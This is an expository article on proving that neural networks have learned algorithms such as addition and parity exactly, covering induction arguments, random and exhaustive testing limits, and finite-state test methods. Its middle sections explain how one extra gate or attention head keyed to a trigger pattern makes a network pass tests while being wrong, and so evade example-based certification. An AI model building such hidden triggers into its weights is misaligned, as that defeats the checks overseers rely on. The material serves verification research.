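# Verifying that a neural network has learned an algorithm perfectly, and how many tests that takes

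## What does it mean for a network to have learned an algorithm perfectly?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that solves every instance of some problem, like the column method children learn for adding whole numbers. A network trained on a task such as addition or sorting sometimes ends up carrying out a step-by-step procedure that no programmer wrote. This procedure is called a *learned algorithm*.

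A network has learned an algorithm perfectly if it gives the right answer on any input, however long. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) call this *perfect generalisation* in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. A programmer can argue that ordinary code works by reading it, but a trained network consists of weights, so people mostly judge it by checking its answers on sample inputs. No finite set of tests can cover inputs of every length. For some networks, finite testing can still establish perfect generalisation, as the example of addition shows.

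### Addition, one column at a time

There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers that makes 10^20 pairs, and a computer checking a billion sums a second would need some 3,000 years to get through them. The column method, however, never handles a ten-digit number. It works from right to left, and at each column it takes two digits a and b and an incoming carry c (0 or 1), writes one digit s, and hands a carry c′ to the next column, such that

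a + b + c = s + 10c′.

When two numbers are added column by column, each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. Every sum done this way is a sequence of those cases.

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to add in this way, and most of the terms needed here come from their design. The *environment* is the memory outside the network. In their design it is a scratch pad with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, and each row has a movable pointer. The *controller* is the trained network, which chooses the next action at each step, such as moving a pointer, writing a digit or calling a subprogram. Its *observation* is the small part of the environment that it receives as input at that step, here the four values under the pointers. The steps for 96 + 125 are as follows,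 with a missing digit counting as 0.

| Column | Digits | Incoming carry | Digit written | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 9, 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An *execution trace* is the full record of a run, with every observation, call and action in order. The trace that Reed and de Freitas print for this sum is more detailed than the table. In the units column, the controller writes a 1 in the answer row, moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 there, moves the pointer back, and then calls a subprogram that shifts all four pointers one column to the left. A tester with the trace can check each of these steps as well as the final answer, 221.

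The last term is *certificate*, a finite set of checks that proves a network correct, given stated assumptions. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) gives a formal version for finite domains. It starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of functions that the network might be computing, as far as the tester knows. A set of tests is a certificate if every function in the class that passes all of them agrees with the correct function on every input. The number of tests needed therefore depends on both the task and what the tester can rule out beforehand.

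Suppose the tester knows only that, for a single column, the network maps each of the 200 cases to a fixed digit and carry. Each case has 20 possible outputs, so the class of functions the network could be computing has 20^200 members. Testing all 200 cases gives a certificate, and none can be skipped, because for each case the class contains a function that is wrong only on that case.

### Accuracy, correctness up to a size, and perfect generalisation

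The claim that a network "has learned addition" may mean that it scores well on randomly drawn sums, that it is right on every sum up to some tested length, or that it is right on every sum of every length. Only the last is perfect generalisation, but people often treat evidence for the weaker claims as evidence for it.

A network can be highly accurate on random sums and still have a known, systematic fault. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote the weights for decimal addition directly into small language models, without training. All ten adders scored 100% on 3,000 random sums each, a hundred at every length from 1 to 30 digits. Yet the agent reported that each adder can fail when five to eight neighbouring columns all have digits that sum to 9. In such a column the outgoing carry equals the incoming one, so the correct digit at the left end of the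 run depends on the carry entering at the right end. For example, 444,444 + 555,555 is 999,999, but 444,445 + 555,555 is 1,000,000. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a run of eight such columns starts at any given place about once in a hundred million times, and random testing will almost never produce one.

Trained language models make mistakes near the same place. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, on random sums of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. One of the two main kinds of error was to carry when a column summed to 9, or to omit the carry when it summed to 10. These errors were roughly independent, so if each has probability p, a sum with k such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a thousand, a sum with two such columns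 is right 99.8% of the time and a sum with a thousand of them 37% of the time, so a score on short sums is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones.

Testing every input of a given size catches errors that a random sample can miss. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, did this for binary adders built as neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all apply one learned local rule. Their adders got every output bit right on random inputs. The researchers then retrained some adders with the same code and tested them on every possible pair of inputs. Of thirteen 4-bit adders, eleven were correct on all 256 pairs and two missed one pair each. The two 8-bit adders failed on 7 and 6 of the 65,536 pairs. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would miss all seven of the first 8-bit adder's errors about nine times in ten.

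Eleven of those small adders are therefore known to be correct up to the tested size, but this doesn't show that they are correct on longer numbers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) constructs a controller for binary addition that reproduces the correct trace on every pair of numbers up to three digits long, the lengths used in training, but stops too early on longer ones. Testing every short sum and checking every intermediate step cannot distinguish it from a correct adder. It is also not much larger than the correct controller it was built from, with 14 internal states instead of 11.

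### Why ask for more than high accuracy?

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) make the general case for *exact learning*, a term they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Ordinary machine learning keeps the average loss small, which for right-or-wrong answers means the probability of error on inputs drawn from some distribution. Exact learning concerns the worst-case loss, which is 1 if the system gets any input wrong and 0 otherwise. They argue mainly that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know which inputs it will receive, so there is no single distribution to average over, and doing well under every distribution amounts to being right on every input. This standard at least makes sense in arithmetic and logic, where fixed rules determine the right answer for each well-formed input, but it would make much less sense for recognising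 photographs.

One of their examples shows how much the two standards can differ. When comparing two m-bit numbers, the rules "the left one is greater" and "the left one is greater or equal" disagree only if the numbers are equal, which happens for a fraction 2^(−m) of all pairs. At 32 bits that is about one pair in four billion, so a network that has learned the wrong rule will look perfect on any ordinary random test.

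György and colleagues concede that existing methods may eventually remove the embarrassing mistakes for most practical purposes. But they argue that as people hand more decisions to AI systems, even an unlikely mistake becomes unacceptable if it could lead to catastrophe. This does not show that every application needs exactness, since a chatbot that gets one sum in ten million wrong harms almost nobody. The argument is stronger where a computation chains millions of steps, or where somebody has a motive to search for an input that causes a mistake. Some researchers now pursue exactness directly. For example, *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives conditions for learning graph algorithms exactly, in the theoretical limit of infinitely wide networks.

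György and colleagues also grant that verifying exactness is very hard. They note that even for comparing two m-bit numbers, a tester might have to run the network on all 2^(2m) inputs. The tester might need that many because they treat the network as a black box and know only its answers.

### How 200 cases cover every length

If a tester can see only a network's inputs and outputs, and the inputs can be any size, no finite set of tests can prove that the network has learned an algorithm perfectly. For any finite set of sums, some function gets all of them right and others wrong. A finite check can prove perfect generalisation only together with an argument that every run, however long, consists only of steps already checked. For addition, a short proof by induction establishes this.

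Suppose the network has passed all 200 column tests. Write A and B for the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, S for the number formed by the k digits written so far, and c for the current carry. The claim is that after k columns

A + B = S + 10^k · c.

Before the first column k is 0, nothing stands in the answer row and the carry is 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds after k columns. The network meets the next two digits, a and b, together with the carry c. This is one of the 200 cases, so it writes the right digit s and the right carry c′, with a + b + c = s + 10c′. The two inputs, taken one digit further, now add up to

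A + B + 10^k · (a + b) = S + 10^k · (a + b + c) = (S + 10^k · s) + 10^(k+1) · c′.

The bracket on the right is the answer row with its new digit, so the claim also holds after k + 1 columns, and therefore after any number of columns. When the digits run out, the last carry becomes the leading digit of the answer, so the sum is correct for numbers of any length.

A tester can combine the 200 tests into a single sum of two 200-digit numbers. With an incoming carry of 0, 55 of the 100 digit pairs produce a carry of 0 and 45 produce a carry of 1. With an incoming carry of 1, 45 produce a carry of 0 and 55 produce a carry of 1. Each carry value is therefore the incoming carry in 100 cases and the outgoing carry in 100 cases. Because these counts are equal, a theorem of Euler's about walks on graphs shows that a tester can chain all 200 cases together, using each exactly once. If the trace of that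 one run is correct at every column, the induction holds, so which steps the tests contain matters more than the number of inputs.

The proof assumes that the network receives only the current column and the carry, and that it keeps no other information from earlier columns. If the input also included, say, the column's position, then "7, 5, carry 1" in the third place and in the three-thousandth would be different cases, and testing one would not show whether the network gets the other right. A hidden memory could hold a count of the columns done so far, and the same input could then produce a correct digit early in the run and a wrong one later. The three-digit adder of Papazov and colleagues fails in this way, because its internal states let it behave differently once a number is longer than those it was trained on. Together, the two assumptions reduce the hypothesis class from all functions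 on pairs of numbers to the 20^200 column tables, for which 200 tests are enough.

The argument also assumes that something moves the network to the next column, keeps the carry intact and stops at the end. A *trusted part* is anything that a certificate assumes to be correct without testing it. A tester can test some of these parts too, with few extra cases. For example, if the network itself has to recognise where each number ends, either row can also contain an eleventh symbol, "blank", and the table grows from 200 cases to 11 × 11 × 2 = 242.

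Real networks do not satisfy the memory assumption by default. The controller of Reed and de Freitas is a recurrent network, and in their adder its internal state persists from one column to the next. The induction therefore does not apply to it, even though they reported correct sums of up to 3,000 digits. Cai and colleagues were the first to make a trained network satisfy the assumption, using recursive programs that clear the controller's memory at each call. Their check took 20,181 sums because each call in their adder spans two neighbouring columns instead of one, and the controller takes several actions within each call.

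## How much can tests on whole inputs show?

The induction for addition relies on checking single columns and knowing what the network receives at each one. Often a tester can do neither, and can only give the network a complete input and compare its answer with the right one. Such tests can put an upper bound on how often the network errs on a given kind of input. If there are finitely many inputs, enough tests can also prove the network correct on all of them, but for some common classes of network this requires testing every input.

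### What a clean run of random tests shows

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from some distribution and the network answers all of them correctly. Let p be the network's error rate, meaning the probability that it is wrong on one input drawn from the same distribution. The network passes one test with probability 1 − p and all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the usual upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only some small probability α:

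(1 − p)^N = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/N).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and ln(0.05) is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the Rule of Three. The ten adders that an AI agent wrote without training each passed 3,000 random sums, which supports an error rate below about 0.1%. That limit still allows for the systematic fault that the agent reported in each adder.

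The limit never reaches zero, because α^(1/N) is less than 1 for every finite N. For example, a network with an error rate of 1/N² has only about a 1/N chance of failing at least one of N random tests. The limit also falls slowly, since halving it takes twice as many tests. A network that confuses "greater" with "greater or equal" on 32-bit numbers is wrong on one pair in 2^32, and bringing the limit down to that rate would take about 13 billion tests without a failure.

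Background knowledge can lower the limit, but then the conclusion rests partly on that knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. If the analyst starts from a probability distribution centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, the same 167 patients give a 95% limit of 0.11%. Even among the symmetric starting distributions that statisticians use to express ignorance, the limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8%.

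The same thing happens with the claim that a network is perfect. Suppose a tester starts at even odds that the network is perfect and considers every error rate equally likely if it isn't. After 3,000 clean tests, this tester should put the odds of perfection at about 3,000 to 1. Another tester also starts at even odds but believes that an imperfect network would err about once in a billion inputs. The same 3,000 tests should barely change this tester's odds.

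### Failures that random inputs miss

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a neural cellular automaton called the Neural GPU, which runs for more rounds on longer inputs. They reported that it learned a method for binary multiplication that generalised perfectly "at least as far as we were able to test", which was about 2,000 bits.

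A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, looked for inputs that break such networks. Their addition models were right on more than 99% of random sums much longer than those used in training. This was under strict scoring, where a single wrong digit made a 100-digit answer count as wrong. But binary adders typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 columns, and most decimal adders stopped working reliably after 6.

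Random sums rarely contain such carries because they rarely contain long runs of columns that sum to 9. At most a few random 100-digit sums in a million contain a carry that travels eight places, so an adder that failed only on those sums would usually pass 10,000 random tests.

Adding long carries to the training data did not fix the problem. Models trained this way on 20-digit numbers usually got carries of length 20 right but not carries of length 30. Price and colleagues also trained one decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models. It was at least 33 digits for about 5.5%, and 112 for the best model. Extrapolating from these few, the researchers estimated that finding a model that could handle carries of 1,000 digits would take some 200 million training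 runs.

A multiplication model with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could compute 2 × 2, but got it wrong when 99 zeros stood in front of each 2. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. There are 10^200 pairs of 100-digit strings, so random testing will almost certainly miss all 100 of these. The multiplication models also failed much more often than on random pairs when the two numbers were chosen so that their product was 10^100 or 10^100 − 1, which forces long carries. Models trained from different starting points failed on different zero-padded pairs, so averaging several models could remove those errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

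These networks are ten years old and small by today's standards. But rare failures still take just as many tests to find, and newer models also have isolated gaps.

### Testing every input up to a size

Exhaustive tests can find such gaps, as they did in the 8-bit adders described earlier. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines a model's *zero-error horizon* as the largest n for which the model answers every instance up to size n correctly, with the prompt held fixed and no randomness in the output.

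Sato measured the horizon of GPT-5.2, a language model from December 2025 that newer models have since replaced. The model had no calculator and was told to give only the answer. It correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, which is 15,876 products if the order of the factors counts, but it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 when the correct product is 10,414. It was also asked whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It was right on every string of up to four digits and wrong on 11000.

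Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. A horizon also holds only for the prompt used in the test. The 14-billion-weight model in the same family had a horizon of 26 with one wording of the multiplication question and 43 with another. The wording is part of a language model's input, so a test of every pair of numbers still covers only a sample of the questions users might ask.

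Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical because adding one bit to each operand quadruples the number of tests. For general enough kinds of network, no algorithm can compute an input length at which testing can safely stop.

### Choosing the tests

Well-chosen tests can settle a question with far fewer inputs than random or exhaustive ones. A single test with two equal numbers distinguishes the earlier rules "greater" and "greater or equal", but György and colleagues prove that random examples do so very slowly. Suppose two functions disagree on a fraction δ of inputs. The probability that N random examples all miss the disagreement is at least 1 − Nδ, which is more than one half if N is below 1/(2δ). When they all miss it, the examples look the same whichever function produced them, so any method of deciding between the two must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Its overall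 probability of failing on that function is therefore at least 1/4. For the two rules on 32-bit numbers, this applies to every sample of fewer than about two billion examples.

The *certificate size* of a function f in a hypothesis class H is the number of tests in its smallest certificate, which is the fewest tests a proof can use. Learning theorists call such a certificate a *teaching set*, because a teacher could use it to convey f to a student who knows only that the function is in H. The certificate size is 1 if H contains only the two comparison rules, and 200 for the column tables used in addition.

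Every finite class H of yes-or-no functions, however large, contains at least one function with a small certificate. We can find such a function by picking an input on which the remaining functions disagree, keeping only the functions that give the less common answer, and repeating until one function is left. Each round removes at least half of the functions, so this takes at most log₂|H| rounds, and the chosen inputs are the remaining function's certificate.

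Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give an example using *threshold gates*. A threshold gate multiplies each input by a fixed whole-number weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. A circuit consists of such gates wired together, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Two gates can recognise the n-bit strings in which either exactly one bit or every bit is 1. A tester can rule out every other function computed by a circuit of at most two gates and depth two by checking only the strings with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n ones. For 20 bits, that is 232 tests out of 1,048,576 possible inputs.

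Other functions are much harder to certify. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the class of reasonably short formulas built from AND and OR contains functions whose certificates grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that slightly enlarging this class makes every function in the original class hard to certify, so a tester has much less reason to hope that the function they care about is an easy one.

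### Why disjoint errors force many tests

Their proofs rely on a short counting argument. Suppose that the hypothesis class contains k functions that differ from the correct function f, and that no two of them are wrong on the same input. Then every certificate for f has at least k examples.

An example rules out a wrong function only if that function gives the wrong answer on it. No two of the k wrong functions err on the same input, so each example rules out at most one of them. With fewer than k examples, at least one wrong function fits them all, so the examples are not a certificate.

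The task is then to find many wrong functions whose errors don't overlap. If we choose t of the n input bits, they can take 2^t patterns. Each pattern defines a *trigger block*, the set of all inputs with that pattern in the chosen positions, and these blocks don't overlap. If for every pattern the class contains a function that is right outside the pattern's block and wrong somewhere inside it, the certificate needs at least 2^t examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call these functions *deceivers*.

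### One extra gate

A threshold circuit needs only one more gate to become a deceiver, a gate that detects the trigger pattern. For the pattern 1, 0, 1 on three chosen bits, the gate computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2. Only the pattern reaches 2, because any wrong bit lowers the total. In general, the gate adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts those that should be 0, and outputs 1 if the total is at least the number of 1s in the pattern.

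The new gate must then override the circuit's answer. Suppose the output gate has weights w₁, w₂, … and threshold θ. Its inputs are all 0 or 1, so their weighted sum is at most the sum of the |wⱼ| in absolute value. Let M be the sum of the |wⱼ| plus |θ| + 1. The construction connects the new gate to the output gate with weight M or −M. If the trigger pattern is absent, the new gate contributes nothing and the circuit works as before. If the pattern is present, a weight of M forces the output to 1 and a weight of −M forces it to 0. For each block, the construction uses whichever forced answer is wrong on at least half of the block's inputs.

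This proves the theorem that if a circuit with at most s gates and a depth of at least two computes f, then certifying f among circuits with up to s + 1 gates and the same depth takes at least 2^t examples, for every t up to n. When t equals n, each block is a single input, so the certificate must contain all 2^n inputs. Allowing for a third gate therefore raises the number of tests for the function on 20-bit strings above from 232 to 1,048,576.

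Other kinds of circuit need slightly more. With AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs, two extra gates and one extra layer are enough. If each gate takes only two inputs, the construction adds at most 2t + 2 gates, because detecting a long pattern takes many two-input gates.

The theorem limits what a tester can rule out, but it doesn't prove that any particular circuit contains a trigger. It wouldn't apply if the tester could show that the network has no spare capacity, but this is rarely possible because networks in practical use have far more capacity than their task requires. Random tests can similarly fail to detect that someone has altered a few weights in a previously correct network.

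### One extra attention head

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, store a list of numbers for each position in the input, and every layer adds something to these lists. An *attention head* is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It scores each position and combines their information according to the scores. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis analyse a simplified transformer in which a head averages over only the highest-scoring positions and all numbers have limited precision.

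Here a deceiver needs one extra attention head in the final layer and six extra numbers in each position's list. Four of these numbers encode whether the position matches the trigger pattern, conflicts with it, or lies outside the t chosen positions. The new head scores matching positions 1, conflicting positions 2, and all others 0. If any position conflicts with the pattern, the conflicting positions score highest and the head returns 0. If every chosen position matches, the head averages over the matching positions and returns 1.

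The last two numbers each carry a copy of this result to the output, where the transformer outputs yes if its final score is zero or more. The construction forces a yes by adding the largest number the format can store, once for each copy. It subtracts that number twice to force a no, because a single subtraction could leave exactly zero, which still counts as yes. The six numbers don't affect the original heads and layers, which compute what they did before. Any function that the smaller transformer computes therefore takes at least 2^t examples to certify within the larger class.

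Transformers used in practice spread their attention smoothly over all positions, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The same difficulty probably remains, because a smooth head with widely separated scores behaves almost like one that attends only to the highest-scoring position.

### Allowing some mistakes

A tester might accept some mistakes, but how much this helps depends on how they state the tolerance. Suppose first that they want to prove that the network makes at most R mistakes on all 2^n inputs. A deceiver is wrong on at least half of its block, or at least 2^(n−t−1) inputs. If R is smaller than that, the tests must still rule out every deceiver, which takes 2^t examples. With 40-bit inputs and a tolerance of 1,000 mistakes, t can be 29, so the certificate needs more than 500 million examples.

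If the tester tolerates a fixed fraction of mistakes, such as 1%, the number of examples needed for the classes in these theorems grows only polynomially with the input length. Fewer examples are enough because this tolerance allows so many mistakes. For 40-bit inputs, 1% is about 11 billion. The Rule of Three requires few tests for the same reason. Under that rule, 300 random tests with no errors support an error rate below 1%, however long the inputs are.

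### Trained networks that recognise correct sums

These deceivers were all constructed, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked at errors that arise in ordinary training. They trained small transformers, with about 205,000 weights each, to check binary addition. Given two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, the network must accept the sum if it is correct and reject it otherwise. To get strong models, they also supplied the correct sum bits, column totals and carries during training. The models received only the two numbers and the proposed sum during testing.

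For each pair of numbers, the researchers used the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped, which makes n + 2 examples. They accepted a model only after it made no errors on two fixed checks, one drawn from the training pairs and one from separate validation pairs. For 10-bit and 12-bit numbers, each check contained 20,000 pairs. They then tested 150 accepted models at each length on the held-out quarter of all pairs.

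| Length of the numbers | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models | Fewest and most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 1 and 29 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 1 and 292 |

At 12 bits, nearly three in ten of the models that had passed both checks still made at least one error. This is consistent with the Rule of Three, which says that a model with no errors on 20,000 random pairs is likely to be wrong on fewer than about 1 pair in 6,700. That bound is somewhat less secure here because the researchers kept retesting each model until it passed. A 10-bit model with five errors is wrong on at most 1 held-out pair in 52,000, so the check had little chance of catching it.

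The faulty models also rarely failed on the same examples. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same held-out example, so by the counting argument it takes at least ten examples to expose them all, and ten well-chosen ones are enough. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models shared no errors with one another, and 40 examples expose all 44.

Random sampling does far worse. To have a 95% chance of exposing all ten of the 10-bit models, a tester would have to draw 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 held-out examples. Comparing this number with ten somewhat favors the chosen tests, because the researchers found them only by running the models on the entire held-out set. The random figure is so high mainly because one model makes just one error. The chance of drawing that example equals the fraction of the set drawn, so exposing this model alone with 95% probability requires drawing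 95% of the set.

Most of the errors involved the correct sum or a flip in one of its three highest bits, so a tester could sample only those cases without knowing the exact errors in advance. At 10 bits, these million or so cases make up a third of the held-out examples and contain 65 of the 72 distinct errors. Sampling only from them exposes faulty models sooner, but some models have just one error among them. A 95% chance of exposing every model with an error in these cases therefore still requires testing at least 95% of them. At 12 bits, one faulty model makes no errors on these cases, so sampling only from them would never expose it.

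The experiment also does not prove that the models with no held-out errors are correct on every input. With 10-bit numbers, there are about 2.1 billion combinations of two numbers and a proposed answer. The held-out set contains 3.1 million of them, and none has a proposed answer that is wrong in more than one bit.

### Does training produce the worst cases?

The lower bounds allow for every function that a network of a given size could compute, but training may never produce most of them. For example, it is not obvious why gradient descent would produce a gate that recognises one 20-bit pattern and reverses the answer. If training yields only a narrow range of functions, a tester might need far fewer examples than the theorems require.

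Back de Luca and Fountoulakis write that the biases of training might make certification easier than the worst-case bounds suggest, but they leave the question open. They also warn against treating their faulty models as examples of the constructed deceivers. Their experiment covers only three lengths, so it cannot show how certificates for trained models grow as the numbers get longer. Models with separate errors on the held-out examples may also share errors elsewhere, in which case one test could expose several faulty models at once.

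The evidence for shared weaknesses is mixed. At 12 bits, the correct sums and the flips of the three highest bits make up two sevenths of the held-out examples but contain 80% of the distinct errors, so the errors have some structure. The Neural GPU adders shared a weakness more clearly, and a handful of sums with 30-digit carries would probably have exposed 94% of the 1,121 models. But the multipliers' errors on zero-padded digits and the transformers' exact errors changed from one training run to the next. Knowing where most models fail helps a tester find bugs, but a certificate requires a proof that no model can fail anywhere else.

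Such a proof exists for a very simple learner, a linear classifier that always picks the boundary furthest from the nearest training examples on either side. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 training examples makes this learner adopt exactly that rule. Comparing two 32-bit numbers is a linear rule on 64 bits, so 130 examples are enough. The proof depends on knowing precisely which function the learner will choose. György and colleagues expect the same examples to work very poorly for a multilayer network, and note that the smallest suitable set grows as the learner becomes more powerful.

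Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest giving the tester more than input-output examples, such as counterexamples from a trusted verifier or access to the network's intermediate computations. Their lower bounds do not apply to a tester with that kind of access, because a deceiver's intermediate steps may expose it even when its final answer is right.

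## Is there an input length beyond which testing can stop?

An input length is sufficient for testing if a network that makes no errors on any input up to that length also makes none on longer inputs. If the network has a small memory of known size, a sufficient length is easy to calculate. If it can write to a scratch pad of unlimited size, no algorithm can calculate one in general. For transformers, the answer depends on how they round numbers.

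### Machines with a known number of states

A *finite-state machine* reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next symbol determine what it outputs and which state it enters. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can compute *parity* by reporting after every binary digit whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far.

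Suppose the correct machine has n states and the tested machine has at most m. If their outputs ever differ, they differ on some input of at most n + m − 1 symbols. Edward Moore established limits of this kind in 1956. The proof pools the states of both machines and sorts them into groups, with two states sharing a group if no input of up to k symbols makes their outputs differ. When k is 1, there are at least two groups, unless all the states behave identically. Raising k by one can only split groups. If it splits none, no later increase will either, because a state's next group depends only on its outputs and on the current groups of the states it leads to. The pool holds at most n + m states, so the splitting must end by k = n + m − 1. If the two starting states still share a group at that point, the machines agree on every input.

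For machines that only accept or reject a whole input, the limit is one symbol shorter. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) gives a limit of 2c − 2 symbols when neither machine has more than c states.

### Fewer tests for the same guarantee

Testing every input up to this limit is usually wasteful. The correct binary adder of Papazov and colleagues, for example, has 11 states and reads four different symbols. If another machine also has at most 11 states, the limit for comparing the two is 21 symbols, and there are about 4.4 trillion inputs of that length.

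Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, described a method that needs at most 450 tests in such a case. Vasilevskii had found it independently in 1973, and testers now call it the *W-method*. It combines two sets of input sequences:

- P contains a sequence leading to each state of the correct machine, and each of these sequences again with every possible next symbol added.
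- W contains sequences that tell the states apart. For any two states, at least one sequence in W makes their outputs differ.

If the tested machine has no more states than the correct one, the tester runs every sequence in P followed by every sequence in W. With 11 states and four symbols, P needs at most 45 sequences and W at most 10. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), the test suite grows only polynomially.

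For parity, W needs only the sequence 0, because the machine's output after a 0 shows which state it was in. P consists of the empty sequence, 0, 1, 10 and 11. Dropping tests that only repeat the start of a longer one leaves 00, 100 and 110. Any machine with at most two states that answers correctly after every digit of these three strings computes parity on strings of every length.

The sequences in W are necessary because the tester cannot see the machine's state. As Chow points out, using every transition once reveals any wrong output but can miss a transition into the wrong state, which may cause a visible error only several symbols later. The 200 column tests for addition avoided this problem because the tester can read the carry, which is all that one column passes to the next.

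### Extra states

The tested machine may also have more states than the correct one. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes these *extra states* as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the machine. If there may be up to e extra states, the W-method inserts every sequence of up to e symbols between the part from P and the part from W. With k input symbols, this multiplies the number of tests by roughly k^e. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the worst-case length of the whole suite as on the order of k^(e+1) · n³ symbols. For parity, the method needs 3 · 2^e tests, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and more than three million for twenty.

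No choice of tests avoids this growth. With e extra states, a parity machine can check whether its input begins with a secret code of e digits. It switches to ordinary parity at the first digit that doesn't match, and gives one wrong answer if all of them match. There are 2^e possible codes and each test begins with at most one of them, so ruling out all these machines takes at least 2^e tests. The same counting argument applied to the circuits with one extra gate.

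The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumed number of states, which Chow left to human judgment. Relying on judgment may be reasonable for a small hand-written design, such as the telephone-switching software to which Chow applied the method. Judging the number is harder for larger programs, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of extra states, as *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes. The number of tests is exponential in the number of extra states, so adding one such variable can roughly square the number of tests.

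### What a limit on states rules out

Suppose a machine computes parity correctly on every string of up to L digits but fails on some longer string. The correct machine has two states, so if the faulty one has m states, the shortest string on which they disagree has at most m + 1 digits. That string must also have more than L digits, so m is at least L.

About that many states are also enough. A faulty machine can count consecutive 0s while the number of 1s is even, and answer wrongly at the (L + 1)th. This takes L + 2 states. A machine that first fails after a thousand digits needs at least a thousand states. A tester who knows that a machine has at most 20 states can prove it correct at every length by checking its answers after every digit of all of the roughly two million 21-digit strings.

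A recurrent network that computes with numbers of fixed size is also a finite-state machine, because its memory can hold only finitely many values. But Papazov and colleagues point out that D numbers of b bits each allow up to 2^(bD) states. Sixteen 32-bit numbers allow 2^512, which is more than 10^154. The sufficient test length is then also about 2^512 symbols, and no computer could process even one input that long. The W-method would need even more steps, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

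A trained network may well behave like a much smaller machine, but tests on whole inputs cannot establish this. A network that uses only two of its possible states gives the same answers as one that counts its steps and fails at some high count, as long as the inputs are too short to reach that count. A tester who wants to rely on the number of states being small therefore needs some evidence from inside the network.

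### Controllers with an unbounded environment

The limit of n + m − 1 applies to machines that only read their input. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues also write on a grid that has no edges, and no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of these controllers from their descriptions. A length L is sufficient if two controllers that produce the same trace on every input of up to L symbols also produce the same trace on every longer input.

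The proof relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program N and input w, the proof constructs two controllers, A and B. Given an input of ℓ symbols, each controller simulates N on w for exactly ℓ steps, using the grid as its memory. A and B take the same visible actions throughout the simulation. Their final actions differ if N has stopped within those ℓ steps and are the same otherwise.

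Every run of A and B ends, and they agree on all inputs if and only if N never stops on w. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length L for them. Running both controllers on every input of up to L symbols would then show whether N ever stops on w. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

A sufficient length exists for each pair of controllers. If they disagree on some input, it is the length of the shortest such input, and if they never disagree, any length is enough. The proof shows that no single method can find this length for every pair. It may still be possible to prove particular controllers correct, and Papazov and colleagues do so for several of the small controllers they extracted from trained networks.

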